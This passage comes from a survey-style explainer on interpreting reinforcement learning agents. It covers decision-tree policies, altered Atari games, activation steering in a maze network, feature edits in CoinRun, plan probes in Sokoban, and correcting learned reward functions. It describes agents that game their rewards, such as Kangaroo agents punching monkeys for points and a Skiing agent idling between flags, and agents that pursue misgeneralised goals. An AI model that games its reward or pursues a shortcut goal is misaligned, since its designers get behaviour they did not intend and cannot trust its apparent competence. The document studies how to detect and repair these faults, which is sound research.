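In 990 of 1,000 states from ordinary play, the ball and the enemy are so close in height that steering by either gives the same action. The ball tree therefore has a fidelity of 99%. If the enemy tree makes 15 borderline mistakes, its fidelity is 98.5%, so the ball tree looks slightly better even though it is the wrong explanation.

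Now suppose the enemy is invisible and the agent, with no enemy to follow, keeps its paddle still. The enemy tree does the same. The ball tree continues to follow the ball and keeps the paddle still only when it is already level with the ball, say in 100 of 1,000 states.

| | Fidelity in ordinary play | Fidelity with the enemy invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Ball tree (wrong) | 99.0% | 10.0% |
| Enemy tree (right) | 98.5% | 100.0% |

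Collecting more states from ordinary play would not help much, because the two rules would still agree in about 99% of them. To tell the rules apart, someone has to separate the enemy from the ball, which they would do only if they already suspected that the difference matters.

### How much of the discovery came from the tree

The tree describes only the SCoBot. The deep agents learned separately, from raw pixels, so the tree doesn't show how they work. It led to a good guess about them, but the evidence for that guess came from tests in which the enemy was invisible.

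One might object that a Pong screen with no enemy is a picture the deep agents had never seen, so it may simply have confused them. A second version of the game mostly answers this. In "LazyEnemy", the enemy stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game easier, if anything. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried it on six kinds of deep agent:

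| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly, which is good evidence that they relied on the opponent's movement. IMPALA's performance hardly dropped, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable.

It is less clear that the agents had a wrong goal. Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as goal misalignment, but an agent that has misgeneralised its goal stays competent at pursuing the wrong one. The agent has learned a shortcut either way, but its scores against a motionless enemy don't show whether it is skilfully matching the enemy's height or is just lost.

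The tree also had unusually accurate inputs, because the software that supplied the objects read their positions almost perfectly from the game's memory. When the researchers made the software miss 5% of objects and shifted the positions by a few pixels, the agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. However, they ran this test on the neural SCoBots, before copying them into trees.

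More importantly, people had chosen which quantities the tree could use. The 769-node Pong tree from Bastani and colleagues took inputs describing the ball and the player's own paddle, but not the enemy. It copied a deep Q-network that played from images, and both scored a perfect 21. Nobody seems to have tested whether that network relied on the enemy, but if it was like the DQN agents that later failed without a visible enemy, the tree described an agent that followed the enemy as one that followed the ball. The tree could not have revealed this shortcut, because its inputs left out the enemy.

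### Repairing the agents

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the Pong agent by deleting the enemy from the list of objects and training again. The new agent averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play with the enemy invisible.

Hiding the enemy could not affect the repaired agent, because it no longer receives any information about the enemy. The repair shows that an agent can play Pong well without this information, by returning the ball at steep angles that the enemy struggles to reach. However, the agent can no longer see where the enemy is and aim elsewhere, which is a legitimate use of the enemy's position.

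Agents trained on Kangaroo showed a different fault, reward hacking. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, the agent completed the level.

The repair worked, but explanation contributed less to it than in the Pong case. Anyone watching the agent punch monkeys could see what was wrong. The extra reward also gave the agent much of the solution, because it rewarded the kangaroo for moving left on some floors and right on others, and gave a smaller reward for climbing. Named quantities made this reward easy to write, which is useful in itself.

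Such a repair can go wrong, as it did in the game Skiing, where the player has to ski between pairs of flags. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there. They then added a reward for speed, and the average score rose to −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for humans.

Bastani and colleagues repaired an agent more directly, in a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. They distilled a network into a 31-node decision tree and used the program Z3 to check mathematically whether the tree could ever lose. The check showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could wobble back and forth and miss. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree with a safer action for this case, ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree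 never loses.

Few repairs come with a proof that covers untested situations. But the proof needs exact equations for how the game behaves, which the researchers did not have for the real Atari Pong. The original network also did not have this fault, which was introduced when the network was copied into a tree. The proof covers only the tree, so the guarantee applies only if the tree plays the game instead of the network.

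### Avoiding the copy, or testing it

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a distilled tree performs poorly when no tree can approximate the network well. SYMPOL, a method from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, avoids distillation by training a tree from the start, using the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains neural networks. A tree's questions have yes-or-no answers, which change too abruptly to show which small adjustment would help. SYMPOL uses these answers when the tree acts, but calculates the adjustments as if the answers changed smoothly.

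SYMPOL produced the lava-crossing agent that had learned only one layout. That agent's policy was itself a decision tree, so reading the tree revealed the agent's fault directly. In Pong, the researchers needed a separate experiment before they could draw any conclusions about the deep agents.

Another approach is to keep the copy and test it by making it act. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) did this with a policy graph, which groups situations under simple descriptions and records how often the agent takes each action in each group. The task was CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The graph used ten descriptions, such as "the pole is falling left", and people could use it to answer questions such as "What will you do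 in this situation?"

Climent and colleagues built a new agent that always took the action the graph gave. It often dropped the pole or ran off the track. They concluded that the descriptions could not express a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving. After they added two descriptions for this, the new agent succeeded in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the original agents. Someone reading the first graph's answers could easily have found them sensible and not noticed that anything was missing.

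The two kinds of agent were equally successful but behaved differently. When they faced the same starting situations, the correlation between their cart movements was only 0.26. The graph captures a strategy that works about as well as the original, but it is a poor guide to what the original will do in a given run. This would matter a lot to someone who wanted to know why a particular run went wrong.

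Other researchers are developing measures of this kind. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extract logical rules from an agent and calculate an "activation rate", which measures how well the rules match what the agent does. They calculate it separately for each action, so a reader can see which parts of the explanation to trust. They also object that methods which summarise a policy by clustering similar situations typically offer no formal way to check how closely the summary matches the agent, or whether it holds in new situations.

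### Shortcuts in other Atari games

Agents have similar problems in other Atari games. Blüml and colleagues have released more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. Easier versions make a better test, because an agent may do worse on a harder game simply because of the added difficulty. To check the difficulty, they had well over 100 people practise the original game briefly and then play both versions. People did better on 13 of the 15 altered games tested than on the originals, while the deep agents mostly did much worse. Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

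Some agents scored 0 on easier versions of their games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road full of traffic, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 when every car was stopped. In Kangaroo, where a mother has to reach her joey, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, leaving nothing in her way. One would expect this if the agent had learned to punch monkeys instead of reaching the joey.

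SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. They coped well with colour changes, but they and the other agents that work from lists of objects still did badly on most gameplay changes, so a readable policy can contain shortcuts too.

Altered games and readable policies therefore work well together. A collapse in the score shows that the agent depended on something in the original game, but not what. The DQN agent in Freeway, for example, evidently needs moving cars, but its score doesn't show why. Researchers can look for a possible reason in a tree, then test it with another altered game.

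### How far readable policies scale

The Pong tree was useful because a person could follow its decision through a few comparisons. That becomes harder as tasks grow. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose joints need continuous control, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that scored 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited its trees to a size of 1,024. They roughly matched the networks they copied on small tasks such as CartPole, but scored 5,023 on HalfCheetah against the network's 8,898. *SPOT* (2025), which proposes a faster way to optimise tree policies, calls scaling them up a key open challenge.

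The number of named quantities grows too. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), the object-based version of Pong has 20 inputs and that of Breakout has 452.

A network can compress the screen into fewer inputs, but those inputs no longer have meaningful names. The Atari trees in *ReShap* (2026) split on 16 features that a network computes, labelled $F_1$ to $F_{16}$. A reader can see that the agent moves left when $F_7$ is above some threshold without knowing what $F_7$ represents. A tree like this for Pong could depend entirely on the enemy's paddle, and a reader couldn't tell. The printed trees also stop after three levels to fit on the page, but the reported fidelity is that of the full trees, which readers do not see.

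## Finding the goals inside a maze-solving network

When a network's internal quantities are unlabelled, researchers have to work out what they represent. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on an agent with a known fault. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, a case of goal misgeneralisation. The network has 3.5 million parameters, and its only input is a small picture of the maze.

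### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour. The routes to the cheese and to the corner often start the same and then split at what they call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese lay outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of those runs.

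Three measurements of the maze gave better predictions:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

A simple statistical model using these three numbers was right in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has more than one goal and that the maze's layout affects which one it pursues.

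Most of the extra accuracy comes from the first measurement. Without it, the model is right 75.9% of the time, while leaving out either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. The third, straight-line distance, is still interesting because it shouldn't matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it, though they are more cautious about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps.

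A designer would know from these results alone that the agent has a wrong goal and roughly when it pursues it. The results came from testing the agent in mazes with the cheese in new places, without looking inside the network.

### Channels that track the cheese

The network produces 128 channels about halfway through its calculations. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, called activations, laid out roughly like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at the channels for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 in which activations were high wherever the cheese was.

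To check whether these channels affect what the agent does, the researchers used activation resampling, which transplants activations from one maze into another:

1. Run the network on maze A and note its most likely action at the decision square.
2. Run it on maze B, which has different walls, and record the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, but replace the activations of those channels with the recorded ones.
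4. See whether the most likely action has changed.

If the channels affect the agent only through the information they carry about the cheese's location, the transplant should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in different places, the agent should often act as if the cheese had moved. In 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action changed 40% of the time when the locations differed and 11% when they matched.

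The gap is good evidence that the channels influence the agent by tracking the cheese. We shouldn't expect the first figure to be 100%, because the agent may be heading for the corner anyway, or the new location may lie in the same direction. But the 11% shows that the channels also carry other information that affects the agent's choices.

A second test gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed, averaged over all open squares, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random.

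| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, moving the cheese makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, but the difference is small. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that it is smaller than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese. Averaging over all squares may also hide large changes at the few where the agent has a real choice.

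### Steering the agent

If the rest of the network gets the cheese's location from these channels, writing a false location into them should send the agent there. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5. That stage of the network has 32,768 activations. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese and tried to send the agent to every square in turn. Their score is the typical probability of each correct step along the shortest path:

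$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$. On 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. At 0.695 per step, the agent has only about a 2.6% chance of following a ten-step path without deviating.

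Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also find cheese in ways the researchers had not identified. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, because the agent's old habit still affected where it went.

The researchers also tried steering the agent by adding or subtracting whole patterns of activations. They made a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with and without the cheese and taking the difference:

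$$\text{cheese vector}=\text{activations with cheese}-\text{activations without cheese}$$

Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so.

The two changes that worked both made the agent worse at its intended task. Repairing the agent would require making it pursue the cheese more or the corner less, and the attempts at both failed. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the subtraction changes what the agent detects rather than what it seeks.

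The 11 channels also represent the intended goal, the cheese. Mini and colleagues did not find corresponding channels for the corner, the goal a designer would want to remove. Someone could perhaps write the cheese's true location into the network in every new maze, but a person would then be supplying the answer each time. These edits would not change the network's parameters, so without them the agent would go back to its old behaviour.

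### Making an agent blind to a hazard

A permanent edit to a network's parameters allows a stricter test of an explanation, because it lets researchers predict which new failures the edit should cause. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, did this with an agent trained on CoinRun, the game in which the coin is always at the end of the level. Besides choosing actions, their network estimates how likely the agent is to finish the level. The researchers divided the credit for this estimate among the activations of a hidden layer:

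$$\text{credit}=\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\,d\alpha\right)\odot A$$

$A$ is the list of activations and $F$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the estimate. The formula gradually raises all the activations from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's contribution along the way. Hilton and colleagues then grouped activations that tended to receive credit together. Some of the groups corresponded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

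They used these groups to explain individual failures, which happened in about 1 in 200 levels. In one case, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so the agent drifted too far right and hit the buzzsaw when it came back into view. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers picked the examples and explained them afterwards.

The edits are much better evidence. If $v$ is the direction in the hidden layer that represents buzzsaws, multiplying the activations by

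$$P=I-\frac{vv^{T}}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}$$

removes that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Hilton and colleagues built this multiplication into the next layer's parameters. They made one agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, then tested each on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed because of each hazard.

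| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to increase. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is probably not a serious exception, since enemies can change direction. The buzzsaw edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. Making them truly invisible caused far more failures (last row), so the network must also detect them in some other way.

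Hilton and colleagues leave open whether edits can improve an agent or only damage it. But their edits are a stronger test than the explanations of past failures, because edits based on a wrong account of the buzzsaw feature would probably have caused different failures than expected, or none.

### The coin the agent seemed to value

The same analysis gave coins positive credit, which looks like evidence that the agent was seeking the coin. Members of Langosco's team later tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published in levels with the coin in random places. Like their own agents, it generally ignored the coin.

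Hilton and colleagues had already described how credit can mislead when two things always appear together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the network's estimate of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training doesn't favour either division, because the total is the same on ordinary levels.

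When Langosco's team ran the credit analysis on levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer received positive credit. In one run they plotted, the estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it saw the coin. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may explain part of the change. But the analysis implicated the wall only after someone had moved the coin, when the agent's behaviour had already revealed the fault.

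An edit might have revealed it sooner. Hilton and colleagues blinded their agents only to hazards, but someone could try blinding an agent to coins and running it on ordinary levels. If it still ran straight to the end, that would suggest it did not need to see the coin, although an agent whose goal was the coin might also run right to look for it. Moving the coin is easier in a video game, so the edit would be more useful where the environment is hard to rearrange.

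Hilton and colleagues found that features were easier to interpret in agents trained on more varied levels. Two of the researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. Their ratings averaged 20% for agents trained on 100 levels and about 84% for agents trained on 100,000. The first group finished about 63% of new levels, and the second finished over 99%. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, and Hilton and colleagues call their theory linking varied training to interpretable features "highly unproven". If it is right, features will be hardest to interpret in agents with narrow training, which are also the agents most likely to have learned shortcuts.

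### Reading a plan before the agent moves

An explanation is more useful if it reveals what an agent will do before the agent does it. Studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, show that explanations can sometimes do this. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Agents therefore do better if they plan ahead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had no built-in game model or planning procedure. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates their consequences and lets the result influence what it does. For every square on the board, they asked whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They asked a similar question about the agent's own steps.

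To look for the answers inside the network, they trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. A probe reads the 32 activations $g$ at a square and gives each possible answer $k$ a score:

$$l_k=w_k\cdot g$$

The five possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. Such a probe has only 160 parameters, so it can't do much planning itself. Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board directly, which suggests the information about future moves was already in the network.

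The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent appeared to consider a short route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues then steered the agent by changing these internal plans, which shows that the plans affected its behaviour.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a closely related agent stores its plans in a form that people can read without probes. They identified 59 of its 96 channels that represent future paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They tested the path channels and the other 37 channels separately, erasing what each group had stored from earlier steps but letting the network recalculate values from what it had just seen. The share of puzzles solved fell by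 57.6% for the path channels and 10.5% for the others. Because the groups differ in size, they also tested 37 random path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

Then they edited the plans to try to change the agent's action. Editing the channels for box movements worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They also understood how the network extends a path from one square to the next well enough to alter it. Strengthening that part of the network by a factor of 1.4 let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 puzzle.

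In 2024, the same group had found that the agent often pauses before acting and that its plan changes faster during the pause. Together, the experiments make a stronger case than the maze study, because the researchers can read the plan, damage it, rewrite it and improve the way the network builds it. Taufeeque and colleagues studied one network in detail and found similar structures in four others. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

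However, neither study looked for a wrong goal. The agents planned to push boxes onto targets, as their designers intended. During training, even a readable plan would have been little help in identifying the maze agent's goal, because it would have led towards the top right whichever goal the agent had.

### Wrong goal or wrong map?

An agent that misses its target may want something else, or it may be mistaken about where the target is. Behaviour alone often doesn't show which, but internal evidence could help. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

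Their behavioural tests found that the model was drawn to keys even when they were useless. In grids where it needed a key to open a door, the model reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were correct, but 75% of the wrong ones went towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

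They then trained a small network to decode the model's internal map of the grid from its activations. The decoded maps had about 70–75% of squares correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. If the decoded map puts the goal two squares to the left of its true position, for example, an unnecessary step left may come from a mistaken map rather than a different goal.

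This is a useful way to apply internal evidence, but the result is weak. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance. At every grid size, the model's moves also matched the real grid more often than the decoded one, perhaps because the researchers had to turn a blurry map into one definite location for the goal. The model's plans were harder to read than the Sokoban agents'. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time, but it predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time.

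More importantly, the researchers have not yet shown that the model uses these maps, whereas a test did show this for the cheese channels. When they changed the activations in a single layer where they had read the maps, the model's actions did not change. Replacing activations in all layers at once had an effect at some other places in the text.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

Designers may be able to predict an agent's goals without looking inside it. Brown and Young tried to do this using only the training histories of the maze agents that learned to reach coloured shapes. They studied 108 agents with different training histories and later expanded the set to 298. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen in training.

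Their method gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. When an agent trains on an object, the features of that object gain value until the total reaches a set level. Some features gain value faster than others. In symbols, an object with features $\phi$ has the value $\phi\cdot Sw$, and training on it changes the underlying numbers $w$ to

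$$w'=w+\frac{\tau^{-1}-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi$$

The matrix $S$ controls how fast each feature gains value, and $\tau^{-1}$ is the level at which training stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this level is 5 and that shape gains value four times as fast as colour. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
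| After training on the red cross | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| After training on the red ring | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

At the start of the second stage, the red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. Training adds the missing 4 points, 0.8 to red and 3.2 to ring. No crosses appear in the second stage, so the cross keeps its 4 points. The red cross is now worth 5.8 and the red ring only 5. The method would therefore predict that the agent still prefers its old goal to its new one, even though it has learned to reach the new one reliably.

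Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers for all 298 agents. Their method predicted the agents' choices better than several simpler alternatives. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it could also predict the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the method may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

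This is useful for alignment because a designer could compare training plans before using them. But Brown and Young knew which features mattered, because they had built a world of coloured shapes. A list of colours and shapes would not have predicted that the cheese-seeking agent would learn to go to a corner. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one random starting point for each training history.

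### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, try to prevent wrong goals without explaining them. Suppose that 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner still succeeds in the other 99%, so ordinary training gives it little reason to change. Their approach is to train on mazes with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a maze $\theta$ and the return the agent's policy $\pi$ gets:

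$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Regret is high in exactly the mazes where the agent walks past the cheese. A second program looks for such mazes and adds more of them to training, so nobody has to know in advance that the corner is a shortcut. In a maze task much like the one Mini and colleagues studied, agents trained the ordinary way learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes separated the cheese from the corner. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1% of the mazes did.

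Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy close to the best possible on this measure cannot do badly by pursuing the wrong goal on any of the available levels. The proof assumes that training can reach such a policy and that the reward is correct even in rare situations. In practice, the program must estimate the best possible return, which can be difficult. In a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor.

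The program must also be able to produce the revealing mazes. If the cheese is always in the corner, replaying old mazes cannot help. A version that edits mazes could still prevent the wrong goal, but only if its edits could move the cheese.

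## Explaining a learned reward function so that a person can correct it

Training on high-regret mazes works only if the reward function is right, and for many tasks nobody can write down the right one. Giving an agent a point for reaching cheese is easy, but listing everything that makes driving safe or an answer helpful is much harder. Designers therefore often infer the reward function from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, they look for a reward that would explain how someone performed the task. In preference learning, people say which of two runs is better, and a program fits a reward to their choices.

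A learned reward can be wrong, so it is worth inspecting before an agent trains on it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that a reward may be easier to inspect than a policy. In an example they borrow from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor being driven to the airport cannot predict the driver's next turn but knows where the car will end up. Similarly, an agent's reward can be simple even when its policy is complicated, and Michaud and colleagues expect this difference in complexity to grow as agents become more capable.

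### Why many rewards fit the same data

Preference learning usually assumes that people tend to prefer the run with more reward, but not every time. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a run $\tau$, the chance that someone prefers run $A$ to run $B$ is

$$P(\tau_A\succ\tau_B)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_A)}}{e^{R(\tau_A)}+e^{R(\tau_B)}}$$

The program looks for the reward function that makes the observed rankings most probable. Often there are many equally good ones.

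Suppose the family with the sock robot ranks pairs of runs instead of writing a reward function. The program fits a reward function that gives each sock $w_1$ points for being in the basket and $w_2$ points for being under the window. Since the basket is under the window in every run, only the sum $w_1+w_2$ affects the predicted rankings. If one run delivers three socks and another delivers one, any two weights that add up to 1 give totals of 3 and 1, and so a predicted 88% chance that the family prefers the first run. Different weights with the same sum can give different totals only once the basket moves away from the window.

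| Weights (basket, window) | Sock in basket under window | Sock in basket in hall | Sock on floor under window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (intended) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A thousand more rankings would not help while the basket stays where it is. Unlike the robot's original fault, this one is in the reward, so a robot that correctly maximizes the reward defined by the weights in the second row will leave socks on the floor.

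Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three simulated robot tasks to measure how badly learning a reward from preferences can fail. They generated 52,326 rankings from a known true reward, fitted a network to them, and trained agents on the reward it learned.

| Task | Accuracy on new rankings | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
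|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing agents above the successful ones, so the failing agents had optimized the rewards they were given. Someone who checked only how accurately the rewards predicted new rankings would have approved all three.

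### Early attempts to look inside a learned reward

Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. In one test, an agent crosses a small grid and earns 1 point for covering a goal block. They trained a network to predict this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each move. Predicting it correctly requires both pictures, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent covers it.

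Saliency maps showed that the network depended almost entirely on the later picture. The researchers guessed that it gave a reward whenever no goal block was visible, which works in ordinary play because the agent hides the block by standing on it. They confirmed this by testing the network on impossible pictures they made by hand. Its output was close to 1 when a picture had no goal block anywhere, and close to 0 when there were two, one of them under the agent.

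They also found that a reward network for the Atari game Seaquest relied mainly on the score display. The digits change when the player earns a point, so the network could predict reward by detecting that change.

In both cases the researchers used the map to form a guess and tested it with altered pictures, as Atrey and colleagues recommend for saliency maps of policies. But Michaud and colleagues did not use their findings to correct the reward.

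### A loop for correcting the reward

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), add the step in which a person corrects the learned reward. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stops for pedestrians with dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own. The car's reward might therefore favour stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The designers want it to stop for pedestrians or dogs.

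Their method, called REVEALE, starts from ranked runs and works as follows:

1. Work out how probable each candidate reward is, given the rankings, and pick the most probable.
2. Take a situation from the training data and show a tester the reward for it, with a weight for each feature.
3. Ask the tester to accept or reject this explanation.
4. After a rejection, show the explanation from another candidate and ask which of the two is closer to the right reasoning. A tester who knows the correct weights can supply them instead.
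5. Rule out the candidates that conflict with the tester's answers, and return to step 1 until the explanations pass every test.

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives an example explanation for a car that encounters a pedestrian and two dogs. The explanation assigns weights of 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the pedestrian and dogs together, and 0.1 to objects. The tester can see from the low weight for dogs that the car might not stop for a dog alone, even though it handles this situation well.

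The update is an application of Bayes' rule. If $D$ is the set of ranked runs and $C$ the tester's answers, then

$$P(R\mid D,C)\propto P(C\mid R)\,P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

In the simplest version, $P(C\mid R)$ is zero for a reward $R$ that conflicts with any answer and a constant for all other rewards. A reward agrees with a choice between two explanations if its own explanation is more like the one the tester chose than the other. For a neural network, the researchers replace this rule with a penalty that grows with the disagreement.

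They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, one correct explanation from the tester fully determines it. But the explanation in this case is the list of weights, so a tester who can supply it could have written the reward function themselves. Asking the tester to choose between two explanations is more realistic. In theory, each choice between random explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices would eliminate about 99% of them. The researchers warn that explanations may not be random in this way in practice, and their experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

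### How well the loop worked

Mahmud and colleagues tested their method in five small simulated tasks, each with a misleading pattern in the training runs. In WaterWorld, for example, the water was always in the same squares, so a program could confuse water with location. They compared their method with BREX and TREX, two existing methods that use only the ranked runs. The table gives the average reward in new situations, with their method using the tester's choices between explanations.

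| Task | Rankings only | With gradient explanations | With saliency explanations | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Road navigation | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

A gradient explanation shows how much the reward rises or falls as each feature increases. With these explanations, the agents did almost as well as with the true reward in four of the five tasks. Giving the older methods more runs did not have this effect. Their accuracy stopped improving at 128 runs for BREX and 1,024 for TREX, because additional runs from the same source contained the same coincidences.

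The saliency explanations use the size of the gradient but not its sign, so they can show that dogs matter to the reward without showing whether it favours or penalises stopping for them. In DogWalk, agents corrected with saliency did far worse than uncorrected agents. Even a tester who makes no mistakes can make an agent worse if the explanation omits information needed to correct the reward.

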